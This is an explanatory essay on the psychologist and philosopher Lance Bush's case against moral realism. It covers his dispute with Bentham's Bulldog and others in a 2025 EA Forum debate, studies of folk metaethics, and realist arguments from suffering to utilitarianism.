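# Lance Bush on effective altruism, utilitarianism and moral realism

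## Who Lance Bush is and how moral realism enters effective altruism

Lance S. Bush is a psychologist and philosopher who argues against moral realism, the view that some moral facts are true regardless of what anyone values, prefers or believes. Many of the realists he argues with write in or around effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others, and act on them. Some of these realists hold that suffering is objectively bad and argue from this to utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total wellbeing, counting everyone equally. Bush also thinks pain is bad, by which he means that he dislikes it and, other things being equal, doesn't want anyone else to go through it. But he rejects the claim that pain is bad regardless of what anyone thinks about it.

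Lance Bush has bachelor's degrees in psychology and philosophy from Florida Atlantic University (2011), a master's in philosophy from Tufts (2015) and a doctorate in psychology from Cornell (2023), where David Pizarro was his advisor, according to his curriculum vitae (Bush 2024). Most of his research is on folk metaethics, which examines what people without philosophical training take moral claims to mean, and in particular whether they are moral realists. On his website, Bush calls himself "intensely skeptical" of the methods of both mainstream philosophy and mainstream psychology, and much of his work criticises them. He also writes a blog and hosts a YouTube channel, both called Lance Independent (Embrace the Void, *Moral Antirealism with Lance Bush*, 2024).

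He has some ties to effective altruism. His CV lists a Giving for Impact grant from 2017 and an Effective Altruism Grants award from 2018, with no amount or project for either. According to the biographical note for *Mapping metaethics* (2023), a Clearer Thinking podcast episode in which Spencer Greenberg interviews him, he is interested in the psychological factors that inhibit altruism and concern for the distant future, including biases and worries about reputation. He has studied one of these factors, how people judge donors who try to do the most good.

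Bush has produced far more work on moral realism than on effective altruism. Seven of the ten talks and posters on his CV are about metaethics. The other three, from 2016 and 2017, are about the reputation of effective givers. None of the five publications listed there is about effective altruism. The 2023 note seems to be his most direct statement on the movement. In it he expresses a research interest but doesn't judge the movement's aims or how well it pursues them.

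### Metaethics and the idea of a stance

Philosophers commonly divide ethics into three levels, which a single decision can illustrate. Suppose a woman has $5,500 to give away. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's online introduction, that is roughly the average cost of saving a child's life with insecticide-treated bednets. She is also fond of her old school, which needs a new roof.

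Whether she should pay for the nets or the roof is a question in applied ethics, which deals with particular cases. Normative ethics is about what would make either choice the right one. A utilitarian compares the total wellbeing that would result. A deontologist, who thinks certain rules bind us at least partly for reasons other than consequences, would ask whether she promised the money to the school. A virtue ethicist asks what a person of good character would do. Metaethics is about what sort of claim "she should buy the nets" is, whether it can be true, and what would make it true. Two people can agree that she should buy the nets, and even that utilitarianism is the right theory, and still disagree completely about metaethics.

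Bush works almost entirely on the metaethical question, and his definitions depend on the word "stance". In the Clearer Thinking interview he explains a stance as the values, standards, preferences or similar attitudes that a real or hypothetical agent could have about what is right or wrong. Groups can have stances, and in his usage a holy book can too, since we can ask what is wrong according to its rules. A fact is stance-independent if no stance makes it true. Moral realists think there are stance-independent moral facts, and moral antirealists think there are none. When Bush uses the word "objective" he nearly always means stance-independent, but he warned Greenberg that the field's terminology is slippery and that he could not vouch for everyone else's usage.

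Moral facts can be "independent" in this sense and still have something to do with minds or feelings. *Debate: Morality is Objective* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025), a defence of realism by a pseudonymous blogger, gives the example of someone hitting a baby with a hammer. What makes this wrong may well be what it does to the baby, including what the baby experiences. The realist claims that neither the attacker's approval nor society's could make it right.

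Moral realists disagree about what moral facts are like. Naturalists think they are the kind of facts the sciences study. Bush gives the example of a naturalist who thinks moral facts are facts about what increases happiness and decreases suffering, which anyone could investigate. He interprets the writer Sam Harris this way, though he doubts Harris would accept the label. Non-naturalists deny that moral facts reduce to natural ones. Bush admits that it is harder to say what they do believe, but he compares their view to how people think about arithmetic. Nobody finds "two plus two equals four" in nature, yet most people think it is true regardless of opinion. Non-naturalism does not require God, and Bush names Michael Huemer, Russ Shafer-Landau and Terence Cuneo as philosophers whose accounts are, as far as he knows, compatible with atheism.

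Antirealists usually fall into three camps, which differ over what moral sentences mean. For a relativist, "she should buy the nets" means something like "buying the nets fits my standards", so it can be true when one person says it and false when another does, just as "my name is Lance" can. Error theorists think the sentence is an attempt to state a stance-independent fact, but that there are no such facts, so claims of this kind are systematically false. Non-cognitivists think the sentence expresses an attitude, more like a cheer for the nets than a report about them, so it can't be true or false.

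Bush is uneasy with this way of dividing things up, and told Greenberg there was something very strange about how metaethicists had formulated their theories. He uses a broader label for his own position, global normative antirealism, which is the view that no facts about what anyone should do or believe, including moral ones, are stance-independent.

Bush thinks an antirealist can hold other people to moral rules. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he uses "universality" to mean whom a rule applies to, and distinguishes this from stance-independence, which concerns what makes the rule true. He calls the two orthogonal, meaning that an answer to one leaves the other open. A relativist can hold that, by her own standards, every person on Earth who can afford it should give away a tenth of their income. A realist might believe in a stance-independent duty that binds only parents.

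Bush applied the point to suffering in a 2025 forum exchange. He thinks undeserved pain is bad regardless of other people's attitudes to it, because he disapproves of it. He compared this to his opinion that pineapple tastes good on pizza, which he also holds regardless of what others think. A realist about pain would have to believe that it would be bad even if neither she nor the person in pain thought so. This makes it hard to identify a realist from ordinary talk, since an antirealist can also sincerely say "it's wrong no matter what anyone says".

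### Three separate commitments

Effective altruism is a practice, utilitarianism is a theory of right action, and moral realism is a view about what moral facts are.

Theron Pummer and William MacAskill, two philosophers sympathetic to the movement, defend the first of these distinctions in *Effective Altruism* (2019). They argue that equating effective altruism with utilitarianism is a category mistake, because a project is not a normative claim. Their definition also differs from utilitarianism in content. Under it, people try to do the most good "without violating constraints", such as duties not to lie, steal or harm. Utilitarianism includes such constraints only as means to more wellbeing. The definition also allows people to give extra priority to the worse off and to have other projects, whereas a utilitarian standard applies to everything one does.

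They also separate the project from realism, though only in passing. They write that participants need not think of their altruism as obligatory, or as good in any "metaethically heavyweight sense". The movement's online introduction lists four principles, all of which a realist or an antirealist could accept: attention to scale, impartiality, open-mindedness about evidence, and recognition of tradeoffs.

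Utilitarianism and moral realism are also independent of each other. Someone can live by the standard of maximizing total wellbeing while denying that anything beyond people's stances makes that standard correct. A realist, meanwhile, may reject utilitarianism and think the stance-independent facts forbid lying even when a lie would save lives.

Effective altruism, utilitarianism and moral realism often appear together. Effective altruism and utilitarianism overlap in most respects, since both aim at wellbeing, count it impartially, and prefer more of it to less. Realism comes in partly through the language of inquiry. A project that sets out to discover how to do the most good sounds as though there is something to discover, and Pummer and MacAskill write of "whichever impartial welfarist conception of the good is correct". An antirealist can read that as a question about which conception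 best fits the values the participants already hold, but I doubt most people read it that way first. Impartiality can also suggest realism. Most people care more about their families than about strangers abroad, so the belief that the strangers matter just as much can look like something one finds out against one's inclinations. Bentham's Bulldog presents it that way.

Evidence on how many effective altruists are moral realists is patchy. *Informal Poll on Moral Realism Among EAs at EAG Bay Area* (Birnbaum, 2025) describes how Birnbaum and a friend asked about 50 people at a movement conference whether they were moral realists, explaining the term to anyone who did not know it. Antirealists outnumbered realists by roughly two to one. Antirealists who were asked why they cared about effective altruism typically said they had a preference for it. A reply to the post gave figures from two larger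 surveys of the movement, in which realists made up 50.9% of respondents in 2015 and 42.5% in 2017. The three figures come from different samples, one of them an informal poll, so they can't establish that realism is in decline, but they do show that a large share of effective altruists don't hold it.

### The 2025 forum debate

On 24 June 2025, Bentham's Bulldog opened a debate on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, under the heading "Morality is Objective". He began by saying that, unlike many effective altruists, he was a moral realist. Readers could mark their position on a slider above the essay, from 100% disagreement to 100% agreement, and change it later. The thread drew about 220 comments. The poll closed after one day, about two hours after the Forum's newsletter had advertised it, and the staff reopened it when a user complained.

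In that newsletter item, in *EA Forum Digest 246*, Toby described the vote as split. Among 24 commenters whose final slider position appears next to their name, 15 disagreed that morality is objective, seven of them at 100%, and nine agreed. None of the 24 finished at 100% agreement, and Bentham's Bulldog himself moved from 100% to 80%. People who explain their votes publicly are not a random sample of voters, so the overall split may have been different.

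A bigger problem is that voters did not all mean the same thing by "objective", which makes a middling vote very hard to interpret. One voter put the slider at 65% agreement but called antirealism "obviously true", at least if everyone was using words the same way. Peter Wildeford ended at 50% agreement, although he argued throughout that every "should" refers to some standard or goal. He counted facts about which actions best satisfy a given set of values as a form of objective moral fact, but by Bush's definitions an antirealist can accept all of those facts.

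Bush chose 100% disagreement, put his credence in antirealism above 0.99, and said there were few positions he was more confident about. He also linked to two long rebuttals he had already written to Bentham's Bulldog, one with "quackery" in its title. Michael Dickens, another commenter, said that the title and the insulting first line had put him off reading it. David Moss, who has written several papers with Bush, said he preferred a dispassionate and charitable style but pointed out that the posts Bush was answering were polemical too. The debate's opening essay calls the consequences of antirealism "completely nuts". The argument continued elsewhere after the thread slowed down, with reply posts later that week and another in January 2026 urging effective altruists to become nihilists.

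Someone in the thread suggested that antirealists cannot honestly persuade others by appealing to a shared moral view. Bush answered that if he were a utilitarian talking to another utilitarian, he could argue that a course of action would maximise utility. The example is hypothetical, and he did not say there whether he is a utilitarian.

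## Whether moral intuitions are evidence for moral realism

Much of the forum debate was about intuitions, or how things seem to someone on reflection, which philosophers also call seemings. Torturing a baby seems wrong to nearly everyone. Bentham's Bulldog also has the intuition that it is wrong regardless of what anyone thinks, and he takes this as evidence that it is. Bush has no such intuition, and he thinks other people's intuitions give him very little reason to become a realist.

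### The argument from seemings

In *Debate*, Bentham's Bulldog begins by arguing against the alternatives to moral realism. If "torture is wrong" is not a stance-independent truth, he says, then it must be neither true nor false, or false, or true only because of what someone thinks. He finds all three hard to believe. He also argues from grammar against the first. It makes no sense to ask whether "Go Dodgers" is true, because it is not a statement, but people do ask whether abortion is wrong, and they argue that if murder is wrong then so is abortion. Relativists and error theorists already accept that moral sentences are statements, so against them he has to rely on how things seem.

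He defends this by asking how anyone knows anything basic. We believe that there is a physical world and that a thing can't both be a certain way and not be that way, but nobody derives these beliefs from something more certain. They seem right, and we accept them until we find a reason not to. When he sees a table, he believes there is one, although he might be hallucinating. He thinks moral seemings deserve the same trust, and he is more confident that torturing babies is wrong than that the table is there.

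He accepts that intuitions can mislead. For example, people often judge that A and B together are more likely than A alone, which is impossible. But he thinks we recognise the mistake only by relying on another intuition about probability, and that critics of intuition therefore need intuitions too.

Bentham's Bulldog gives the principle behind this in *Two Dogmas of LessWrong*, an earlier essay criticising users of the discussion site LessWrong for rejecting moral realism. The principle is phenomenal conservatism, a theory of knowledge that the philosopher Michael Huemer defends. It holds that if something seems true to you, you have some reason to believe it. For readers who find that too permissive, Bentham's Bulldog offers a more cautious version: if something seems true to competent observers after careful reflection, we have some reason to believe it, unless something defeats it. He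 also describes the case that first convinced him of realism. Long before anyone had moral beliefs, dinosaurs ripped out other dinosaurs' throats. It seems obvious to him that the victims' agony was bad, though no one was there to think so.

### Evolutionary debunking

One well-known attempt to defeat moral seemings appeals to evolution. Natural selection favoured people whose moral beliefs helped them survive and reproduce, and those beliefs would have helped just as much if they were false. So if stance-independent moral facts exist, our beliefs would match them only by a remarkable coincidence.

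Bentham's Bulldog replies that one could tell a similar story about our belief in the law of non-contradiction, and nobody would give up that belief. He thinks we have to weigh the story's plausibility against the belief's. This reply works only for readers who find realism about as plausible as non-contradiction, which antirealists don't.

His better reply is that evolution made us intelligent, and we used that intelligence to work out moral truths, much as we used it to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. As evidence, he cites moral beliefs with no obvious survival value, such as the belief that people on the other side of the world matter as much as those nearby, or that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. If evolution had simply dictated our morality, he would expect us to believe that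 having many children is obligatory. He adds that he believes in God, who could have arranged for evolution to give us true moral beliefs, but he doesn't expect this to persuade atheists.

Survival value alone doesn't explain the odd, impartial beliefs, but an antirealist can also say that we reason about morality by starting from values we already hold and trying to make them consistent. That could lead us to beliefs very different from those that helped our ancestors. The comparison with mathematics is also weak. Another forum user pointed out that anyone who doubts that eight minus three is five can put eight apples in a bag, take out three and count the rest. Counting can't show that there are infinitely many primes, but mathematicians have a proof that they all accept, and moral philosophers have nothing comparable.

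Bush's case doesn't depend on debunking, which means dismissing realist intuitions as products of evolution. Bush co-wrote a 2016 chapter on debunking with Millhouse and David Moss, and one of the three later warned on the forum that the argument relies on disputed psychology. Parts of moral thinking surely evolved, but it doesn't follow that we evolved a tendency to see morality as objective. If we didn't, debunkers can't dismiss realist intuitions this way.

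### Bush's objections

When someone makes a claim about how things seem, Bush first asks to whom they seem that way. In the forum thread, he said that the realist's claims don't seem true to him and that, if anything, the opposite does. Someone who says "It seems wrong whatever anyone thinks" is describing their own impression rather than the act itself, and another person's impression may differ.

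He also thinks that such a report has little force in an argument. He doesn't accept phenomenal conservatism, but says that even if he did, it would give each person at most a private extra source of justification. Someone else's intuition might carry a little weight with him, but not much against his own.

Bush sees no good way to resolve such a clash, whereas two people who disagree about whether there is a table in the room can check by trying to put a cup on it. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a different check in *Two Dogmas*. He says that people who lack the realist intuition are often confused about what moral statements mean, and that most philosophers, who have studied the question, are realists. The realist majority among philosophers is some evidence, though Bush suspects that realist ways of talking are largely a local habit of academic philosophy. The charge of confusion is weaker,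 because an antirealist can just as easily make it against realists.

Bentham's Bulldog may still be right to trust his own intuition. On this reasoning, neither he nor Bush has much reason to change his mind just because the other's intuitions differ. Realists often try to break this stalemate by saying that theirs is the common-sense view and that the burden of proof is on those who reject it. Bush replies that there is little evidence that most people share the realist's intuition.

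Bush believes that undeserved pain is bad whatever other people think. This is easy to mistake for the realist view that it is bad whatever anyone thinks, including Bush himself. The dinosaur case doesn't distinguish between the two views. No one disapproved of the dinosaurs' agony at the time, but an antirealist can disapprove of it now and say that it was bad.

Bentham's Bulldog ran a small Twitter poll in which 82.6% agreed that torturing infants for fun is wrong and would be wrong even if no one thought so. "No one" includes the respondent, but the question still may not identify realists. A relativist could imagine a world in which everyone, herself included, approves of such torture, and condemn that world by the standards she has now.

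### What people mean by moral claims

*Part I* (2025), a blog essay that later responds to Bush, asks what people who protest against a killing take themselves to be doing. They might be expressing a preference, describing how things really are, or doing each in different settings. Psychologists have usually studied this by asking participants to read a claim such as "hitting someone just because you feel like it is wrong", imagine someone who disagrees, and say whether both of them could be correct or at least one must be mistaken. Researchers count "both could be correct" as relativism and "one must be mistaken" as objectivism, their usual word for realism.

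Most participants give mixed answers. Many say that both sides could be right about abortion, but not about racial discrimination. Several researchers have concluded that ordinary people are pluralists, who treat some moral questions as objective and others as relative.

In *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, Bush and Moss (2020) argued that most participants don't understand the question as researchers intend it. In a 2008 study, Goodwin and Darley had asked people why someone else might disagree with them, and had discarded 7 of 102 explanations as misreadings. Bush and Moss coded 100 of the explanations and judged that only 41% clearly attributed the disagreement to different moral values, while 44% gave some other cause and 15% were unclear. One participant supposed that a person who disagreed about robbing a bank must have extreme circumstances in mind. If the two were thinking of different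 robberies, both could be right whether or not realism is true.

The question also gives strange results outside ethics. Bush and Moss cite research by Beebe in which 45% of American participants said that two people who disagree about whether Julius Caesar drank wine on his 21st birthday could both be correct. In China, Poland and Ecuador the figure was around 50%. Only 8% of Americans said the same about whether New York is further north than Los Angeles. The participants who said both could be correct about Caesar probably weren't relativists about what he drank, but meant that either person might be right because nobody knows.

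Asking people directly about objective truth may be no better. Bush and Moss asked 57 American adults to explain in their own words what it means to say that moral truth is objective. After discussing the answers, Bush counted three as clearly giving the intended meaning, and Moss counted none. Twenty-three people described something closer to relativism, for instance that moral truth is objective because everyone has different views. The sample is small and both coders expected to find misunderstanding, but strict marking can hardly explain a result this lopsided. Moss et al. (2025) note that researchers have also used different terms for the same positions and the same terms for different positions.

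This criticism is as much a problem for antirealists who cite the studies as for realists. If participants are answering some other question, their answers can't show that they are relativists.

In *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, Pölzler and Wright (2019) tried to fix the problem by first teaching participants how a moral judgment differs from a claim about the nature of morality, then testing whether they had understood. They also offered answers that covered the main realist and antirealist positions. Participants chose between theories of morality, picked metaphors for moral facts ("discovered" or "cultural inventions", for example), compared morality to other subjects, and interpreted disagreements both in general and about ten particular claims. Pölzler and Wright recruited 172 Americans and excluded 55 for reasons such as inattention or haste, leaving 117. Of their answers, 77% were antirealist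 on the general tasks and 89% on the particular claims. Fifty-nine people gave consistently antirealist answers, and nobody gave consistently realist ones.

Part of the gap between these figures and earlier ones comes from how the earlier studies scored cultural relativists, who think a culture's dominant beliefs make moral claims true. A cultural relativist thinks that when two people from the same culture disagree, one of them is wrong, and earlier studies counted that answer as realist. When Pölzler and Wright scored their own data that way, the share of realist answers on the particular claims rose from 11% to 40%.

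Their study also has problems. Most tasks offered more antirealist answers than realist ones, an imbalance that Pölzler and Wright acknowledge and call hard to avoid. When participants chose between six theories of morality, two of them realist, 32% picked a realist one, close to the 33% expected from random guessing. Their choices weren't random, since 30% chose non-cognitivism and only 4% chose error theory, but the realist share is weak evidence that most people lean towards antirealism. The ten claims also left out extreme cases such as murder and rape, where people might well have given more realist answers.

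Bush and Moss also object that studies that train people first may measure what they would think if they started to study philosophy, rather than what they already think. Pölzler and Wright reply that without some teaching, people may have no determinate view to measure. Bush's doctoral dissertation is titled *Schrödinger's Categories: The Indeterminacy of Folk Metaethics* (2023). Indeterminacy would mean that ordinary moral talk has no settled realist or antirealist meaning, just as most people who talk about the weather have no view on the metaphysics of clouds. Bush could then deny that most people are realists without claiming that most people agree with him.

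### Whether majority opinion matters

Even perfect surveys would not directly show whether moral facts exist. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Greenberg pointed out that asking what people mean by the word "dog" is different from asking about the animals. Even if everyone on Earth were a relativist, realism could still be true. Hopster likewise finds in *The meta-ethical significance of experiments about folk moral objectivism* that current research does not directly address the traditional questions of metaethics.

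The surveys matter to a common argument for realism, which Pölzler and Wright call the presumptive argument. According to this argument, morality seems objective to ordinary people, so we should presume that it is until someone shows otherwise. If morality doesn't seem objective to them, the premise is false. Some realists reply that surveys are the wrong evidence. David Brink says his appeal to common sense is about what moral thought and practice presuppose, and is not a prediction about a Gallup poll. The distinction is fair, but realists then need other evidence of what people presuppose, and Pölzler and Wright say that realists have offered little beyond a few contested thought experiments.

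On the forum, the philosopher Richard Chappell questioned why Bush cared what most people think. He compared arguments to invitations, which people can decline if the premises don't appeal to them, and said a party isn't bad just because most people wouldn't enjoy it. He thought a good argument should surprise, illuminate or help people who already accept its premises and must then decide whether to accept its conclusion.

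Bush answered that he was talking about what people mean by their moral claims, which does depend on how they think and speak. He agreed that moral realism doesn't have to rely on a presumption in its favour, but said that many realists claim one and use it to shift the burden of proof onto antirealists, whom they call radical sceptics. He also said that calling other views "crazy" suggests that the people who hold them are mistaken, and wondered why Bentham's Bulldog did it so often if he was only reporting how things seemed to him.

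Chappell is right that an argument can be good even if most people reject its premises. This defends a realist who says only "this is how it seems to me, and perhaps to you". But in *Two Dogmas*, Bentham's Bulldog claims that very few people lack the intuitions he relies on, and he compares antirealists to people who doubt that the external world exists. Bush is entitled to ask for evidence that so few people lack these intuitions, and a Twitter poll is weak evidence.

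Bush's doubts about ordinary moral talk also explain why he rejects quasi-realism. Quasi-realists think antirealists can keep talking as realists do, for instance by saying that cruelty is really wrong, and explain such talk without stance-independent facts. He told the forum that quasi-realists concede far too much by wrongly granting that ordinary moral talk has realist features worth saving. He has good grounds for calling that concession unproven, but it is harder to say whether it is false, since a survey that participants misread can't show that ordinary talk lacks realist features. Whatever surveys show, anyone who thinks moral sentences express attitudes also has to explain how people can reason with them as if they were statements, which gives quasi-realists a reason for their project.

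### Bush's complaints about philosophers, and one about him

Bush's criticism extends beyond one blogger to analytic metaethics in general, the mainstream of the subject in English-speaking universities. On the forum he described the whole field as a problem and said that better antirealists would avoid much of its current debate. He objects that realists keep appealing to intuition and moral experience without engaging with the psychology of how people think about morality. He is not alone in finding realism's popularity suspicious. Leiter Reports' *David Enoch talks about (what else?) moral realism…* (2024) links to Bush's interview with Enoch, a realist philosopher, calls realism a "fad" in English-language philosophy and suggests that group polarization might sustain it.

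He also called the arguments in *Debate* neither good nor sophisticated, though he said he had seen Bentham's Bulldog argue far better on other subjects. The commenter "both sides brigade", a naturalist sympathetic to the essay, rejected a few of its points and thought that better arguments for realism might exist, but still found many antirealist replies completely unconvincing.

The tone of Bush's "quackery" post had put Michael Dickens off reading it, and he advised Bush to leave out the insults if he wanted to persuade readers like Dickens. Moss replied that answering polemic with polemic seemed more appropriate where that was the norm, as it might be on the blogs but was not on the forum.

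Bush at first told Dickens that Dickens was mistaken, and said that he himself answers realists' arguments comprehensively while Bentham's Bulldog tends to ignore his better critics. Bush later admitted that he could have defended himself better, and took up Moss's point. He quoted a heading from an early post by Bentham's Bulldog, which said that only "Philosophically Illiterate Gender Studies Majors" accept cultural relativism. That explains the tone, but Dickens also had a practical point, since he never reached the arguments. Bush's objection to "crazy" is about more than manners, because a realist who thinks that people without the intuition have made a mistake still has to show what the mistake is.

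## The realist argument for utilitarian values and Bush's objections

Some realists start from what pain is like for the person who has it, and try to get from there to utilitarianism. The comments on *Debate* contain all the pieces of this argument, although nobody there put them together:

1. My pain is bad for me.
2. I am part of the world.
3. So when I am in pain, the world contains some badness.
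4. Other people's pain is bad for them in the same way, so it counts as much as mine.
5. So we should do whatever leaves the smallest total of suffering or, once we count pleasure too, the greatest total wellbeing.

The first three steps come from a commenter who calls himself an "axiological realist", meaning that he thinks some states of the world are objectively better than others. He is probably Aaron Bergman, since he mentions a podcast that matches one by Hastings-Woodhouse, *Aaron Bergman and Max Alexander argue about moral realism*. He asks us to compare two worlds that are identical except that in one you have a terrible stomach ache. He says the world with the stomach ache has more badness in it. He doesn't think this requires anything metaphysically spooky, because people who feel things are as much a part of the universe as anything else.

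### From "bad for me" to "bad, full stop"

Bush rejects the third step. He accepts that there are facts about what each person prefers, and that his own pleasure can be good according to his stance. But something that is good relative to one person's preferences isn't necessarily good relative to Bush's, or good without reference to anyone's, even though that person is part of the world. He told the commenter that his problem with the argument was less that it was spooky than that it was underdeveloped, since he couldn't tell what "more badness" was supposed to mean.

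Taste offers a comparison that Bush doesn't use. Coriander tastes foul to some people, and those people are part of the world, but nobody concludes that the world contains foulness that isn't foulness to someone. A realist can fairly answer that the foul taste is itself an unpleasant experience, and that the badness is in the experience rather than in the coriander. But then "bad for me" has to refer to something in the feeling itself, beyond the fact that I don't want it.

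Another commenter, Mikolaj Kniejski, had written that suffering is always undesirable. Bush replied that this may be true only because we refuse to call a state "suffering" unless the person dislikes it. In that case the claim means only that people don't want what they don't want, which an antirealist can accept. If we define suffering some other way, whether everyone always wants to avoid it is an empirical question, and Bush knows of no data showing that they do. Kniejski pointed out that all animals try to avoid suffering, and that people who don't avoid it sometimes justify this in elaborate ways, for example by saying that it helps them develop. Bush answered that we never need to add that a state is bad independently of anyone's attitudes, and called such talk "total nonsense".

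Another realist in the thread, who distrusts arguments from intuition, argued that the badness of suffering helps explain how we experience it. If you put your hand on a hot stove, the experience inclines you to conclude that you should move your hand, whatever you believed before. Different things hurt different people, but suffering seems bad to everyone who has it, and he thought the simplest explanation is that it is bad. He argued that evolution explains why burns hurt, but not why hurting seems bad. He predicted that even a conscious being built from scratch, with no evolutionary history, would find its suffering bad.

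This is the most interesting version of the argument in the thread. Bush didn't reply to it, but his dilemma applies to it too. If a being must mind a state to count as suffering, then no possible being could prove the prediction wrong. And if suffering is a feeling that makes a creature want it to stop, that already explains why the hand moves. It isn't clear what we would add to the explanation by saying that the feeling is also bad regardless of anyone's stance.

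### Adding up pain across people

Even if the realist is right that everyone's pain is bad, full stop, utilitarianism doesn't follow. Suppose a doctor can treat either one patient whose wellbeing is at −10 or five patients who are at −3 each, and treatment brings a patient up to zero. The five have a total of −15, so a utilitarian treats them. Someone else might give extra weight to people who are worse off, for instance by squaring each figure before adding. That gives 100 for the one patient and 5 × 9 = 45 for the five, so this person treats the one. Both agree that all six pains are bad, and neither favours anyone because of who they are. Both calculations also require that different people's pain can be measured on one scale.

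Comparing the two stomach-ache worlds can't show which rule is right, because they differ only in one person's pain, and any rule that counts pain at all will rank them the same way. Introspection doesn't help much either, because no patient feels the total pain, only his own.

Bush doesn't make this criticism in the thread, but Neel Nanda, another antirealist, made a related one. He said that "suffering is bad" implies only that it is good to avert suffering when doing so requires no sacrifice, and in practice everything requires some sacrifice. To go further, you have to decide whether only consequences matter, what else you value, how to trade it off against suffering, and which beings can suffer.

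Joseph Chu, a realist, proposed that we take the perspective of an impartial observer and add up everything sentient beings value. Bush said this didn't sound very objectionable, but he pointed out that Chu's moral facts are facts about psychological states, so his view isn't the kind of realism Bentham's Bulldog defends. If we can measure such a total, antirealists can agree that it exists and still ask why they should take the observer's perspective.

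The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer offer a realist argument for utilitarian values in their book *The Point of View of the Universe*. Singer began his career as an antirealist who wanted to satisfy preferences, and later became a realist who wants to maximise happiness, according to the Future of Life Institute's *On Becoming a Moral Realist with Peter Singer* (2018). JBentham, a pseudonymous forum user, reports that the book uses evolutionary debunking to weaken the case for utilitarianism's rivals. In JBentham's own version, natural selection can explain our common-sense moral intuitions more easily than it can explain the principle of universal benevolence, which says that everyone's good matters equally. JBentham concludes that we have less reason to distrust this principle than those intuitions. JBentham then asks what matters morally, and thinks the most defensible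 answer is pleasure and pain.

JBentham admits that Kant's categorical imperative, the rule to act only on principles that everyone could follow, might survive debunking just as well, so the argument doesn't single out utilitarianism. The argument also covers who counts and what counts, but not how to combine their pains, which the doctor needs to know. Bush would object to an earlier step, because showing that evolution didn't produce a belief in universal benevolence doesn't show that the belief is true regardless of anyone's stance.

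The last step also moves from "this outcome is better" to "we should bring it about". The commenter who is probably Bergman doesn't make that move. He thinks it would be objectively better to promote happiness than suffering, but sees no clear basis for adding that anyone must promote happiness. Pablo, another commenter, holds a similar view. He is very confident that "suffering is bad" is objective, because he thinks being in agony reveals it to him, and equally confident that "you ought not to kill" isn't.

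Richard Chappell thinks this position is unstable. He argued that if there are true facts about what is valuable, surely the best account of what we have reason to do will be based on them. He said this argument had once converted the philosopher Alastair Norcross to realism about reasons, "at least on that day". A commenter called JKM objected that the argument assumes that value gives us reasons. JKM is right about that, but Bush's question about what "more badness" means is harder to answer if the badness gives nobody a reason to do anything about it.

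### Irrational aims

Bentham's Bulldog also has a more direct argument that we have reasons which don't depend on what we care about. In *Debate*, he describes several people who know all the relevant facts and still have bizarre aims. One wants to eat a car, although it will hurt and he won't enjoy it. Another wants so badly to be skinny that she starves to death and gives up a life of joy. A four-year-old is willing to endure great agony later for a triangular cookie now. If our reasons come only from what we care about, then none of them is being irrational, which Bentham's Bulldog thinks is absurd. And if we have a reason to avoid our own agony whether or not we care about it, then agony seems to be bad, which gives us a moral reason to prevent it in others.

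Several commenters thought antirealists could explain the examples. JKM said that the man who eats the car is irrational because he does care about his wellbeing, and that we would find his aim much less strange if cars were tasty and nutritious. Adam Brady similarly said that someone who procrastinates may be acting against his own stronger desire to get the work done. One philosopher objected that the examples are about self-interest and so aren't obviously relevant to morality.

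Bush accepts that these aims aren't irrational. He was replying to Chappell, who thinks that some goals, such as promoting happiness, are intrinsically more warranted than others, such as promoting misery. To Bush, few things are more obvious than that this makes no sense. He regards goals as facts about agents, and compared calling one goal more rational than another to saying that someone's birthday is more rationally warranted. On this view, the man's wish to eat a car is neither rational nor irrational.

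The birthday comparison goes too far, because people can think about their goals, regret them and give them up, which they can't do with a birthday. An antirealist can explain this without stance-independent reasons, since we often drop a goal when we see how it affects things we care about more. This probably explains much of the force of the starvation example, because it's hard to imagine a woman who cares only about being thin. But Bentham's Bulldog can stipulate that she does, and many people will still feel that she is making a mistake. Bush doesn't, so the argument again depends on how much one person's intuition should count for another person.

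### Reasons for belief

Chappell's more ambitious argument is that some things are good and worth desiring, just as some things are true and worth believing. Philosophers call this a companions-in-guilt argument. It holds that anyone who rejects stance-independent reasons for action because they are mysterious should also reject stance-independent reasons for belief, which Chappell expects most people to be unwilling to do.

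Peter Wildeford, who thinks that every "should" depends on some goal, replied that belief has a built-in goal, which is to represent the world accurately. Chappell answered with an example about emeralds. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and first seen before 2030, or blue and first seen later. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. Two people who have the same evidence and both want the truth could still disagree about emeralds first seen in 2031. Someone who expects emeralds to go on being green will predict green ones, and someone who expects them to go on being grue will predict blue ones.

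Chappell thinks it was unreasonable in 2025 to expect the emeralds of 2031 to be blue, even if they do turn out to be. The goal of having true beliefs can't fully explain why, because both people have that goal. Wildeford called this a highly effective reply and accepted that "reasonable" is relative to goals as well. He still saw a difference between the two cases, because nobody can argue without using some standards for belief, whereas we can coherently describe worlds with very different moral standards.

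Bush rejects stance-independent reasons for belief on separate grounds, so the argument doesn't require him to give up anything he wanted to keep. He thinks some ways of forming beliefs are better than others, but only relative to someone's stance. Another commenter worried that people could then say they were justified in accepting unsound arguments. Bush replied that they could say that even if realism about reasons for belief were true. He would still care about the truth either way, because people who ignore it face consequences.

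That is a good answer to the commenter, but it doesn't deal with the emeralds, which Bush didn't discuss. If someone expects blue ones, none of their predictions will fail until 2030. If we say that their way of predicting has never worked with other stones, they can redescribe those as well. Bush could say that he reasons in terms of green and has no deeper justification. That would be consistent, but Bush could fault the other person only by standards they don't share. Realists aren't much better off, because even if they say that a stance-independent fact favours green, they still have to explain how anyone knows it.

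### Whether goal-relative "shoulds" amount to nihilism

Chappell also told Wildeford that his view was really nihilism. "If you want X, you should do Y" means only that Y is worth pursuing if X is, which leaves open whether X is worth pursuing. We could work out what a racist should do given his goals, what an anti-racist should do given hers, and so on for every possible goal, without finding a reason to do any of it. Chappell compared this to an irrigation system with no water.

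Wildeford thought that the word "nihilism" had connotations he didn't accept. We don't debate racist advice, he said, because we aren't racists, and he couldn't see any other way to settle the matter. Chappell replied that this confuses how we decide a question with what the question is about. Scientists also have to rely on their own judgment, but it doesn't follow that their conclusions are only about themselves.

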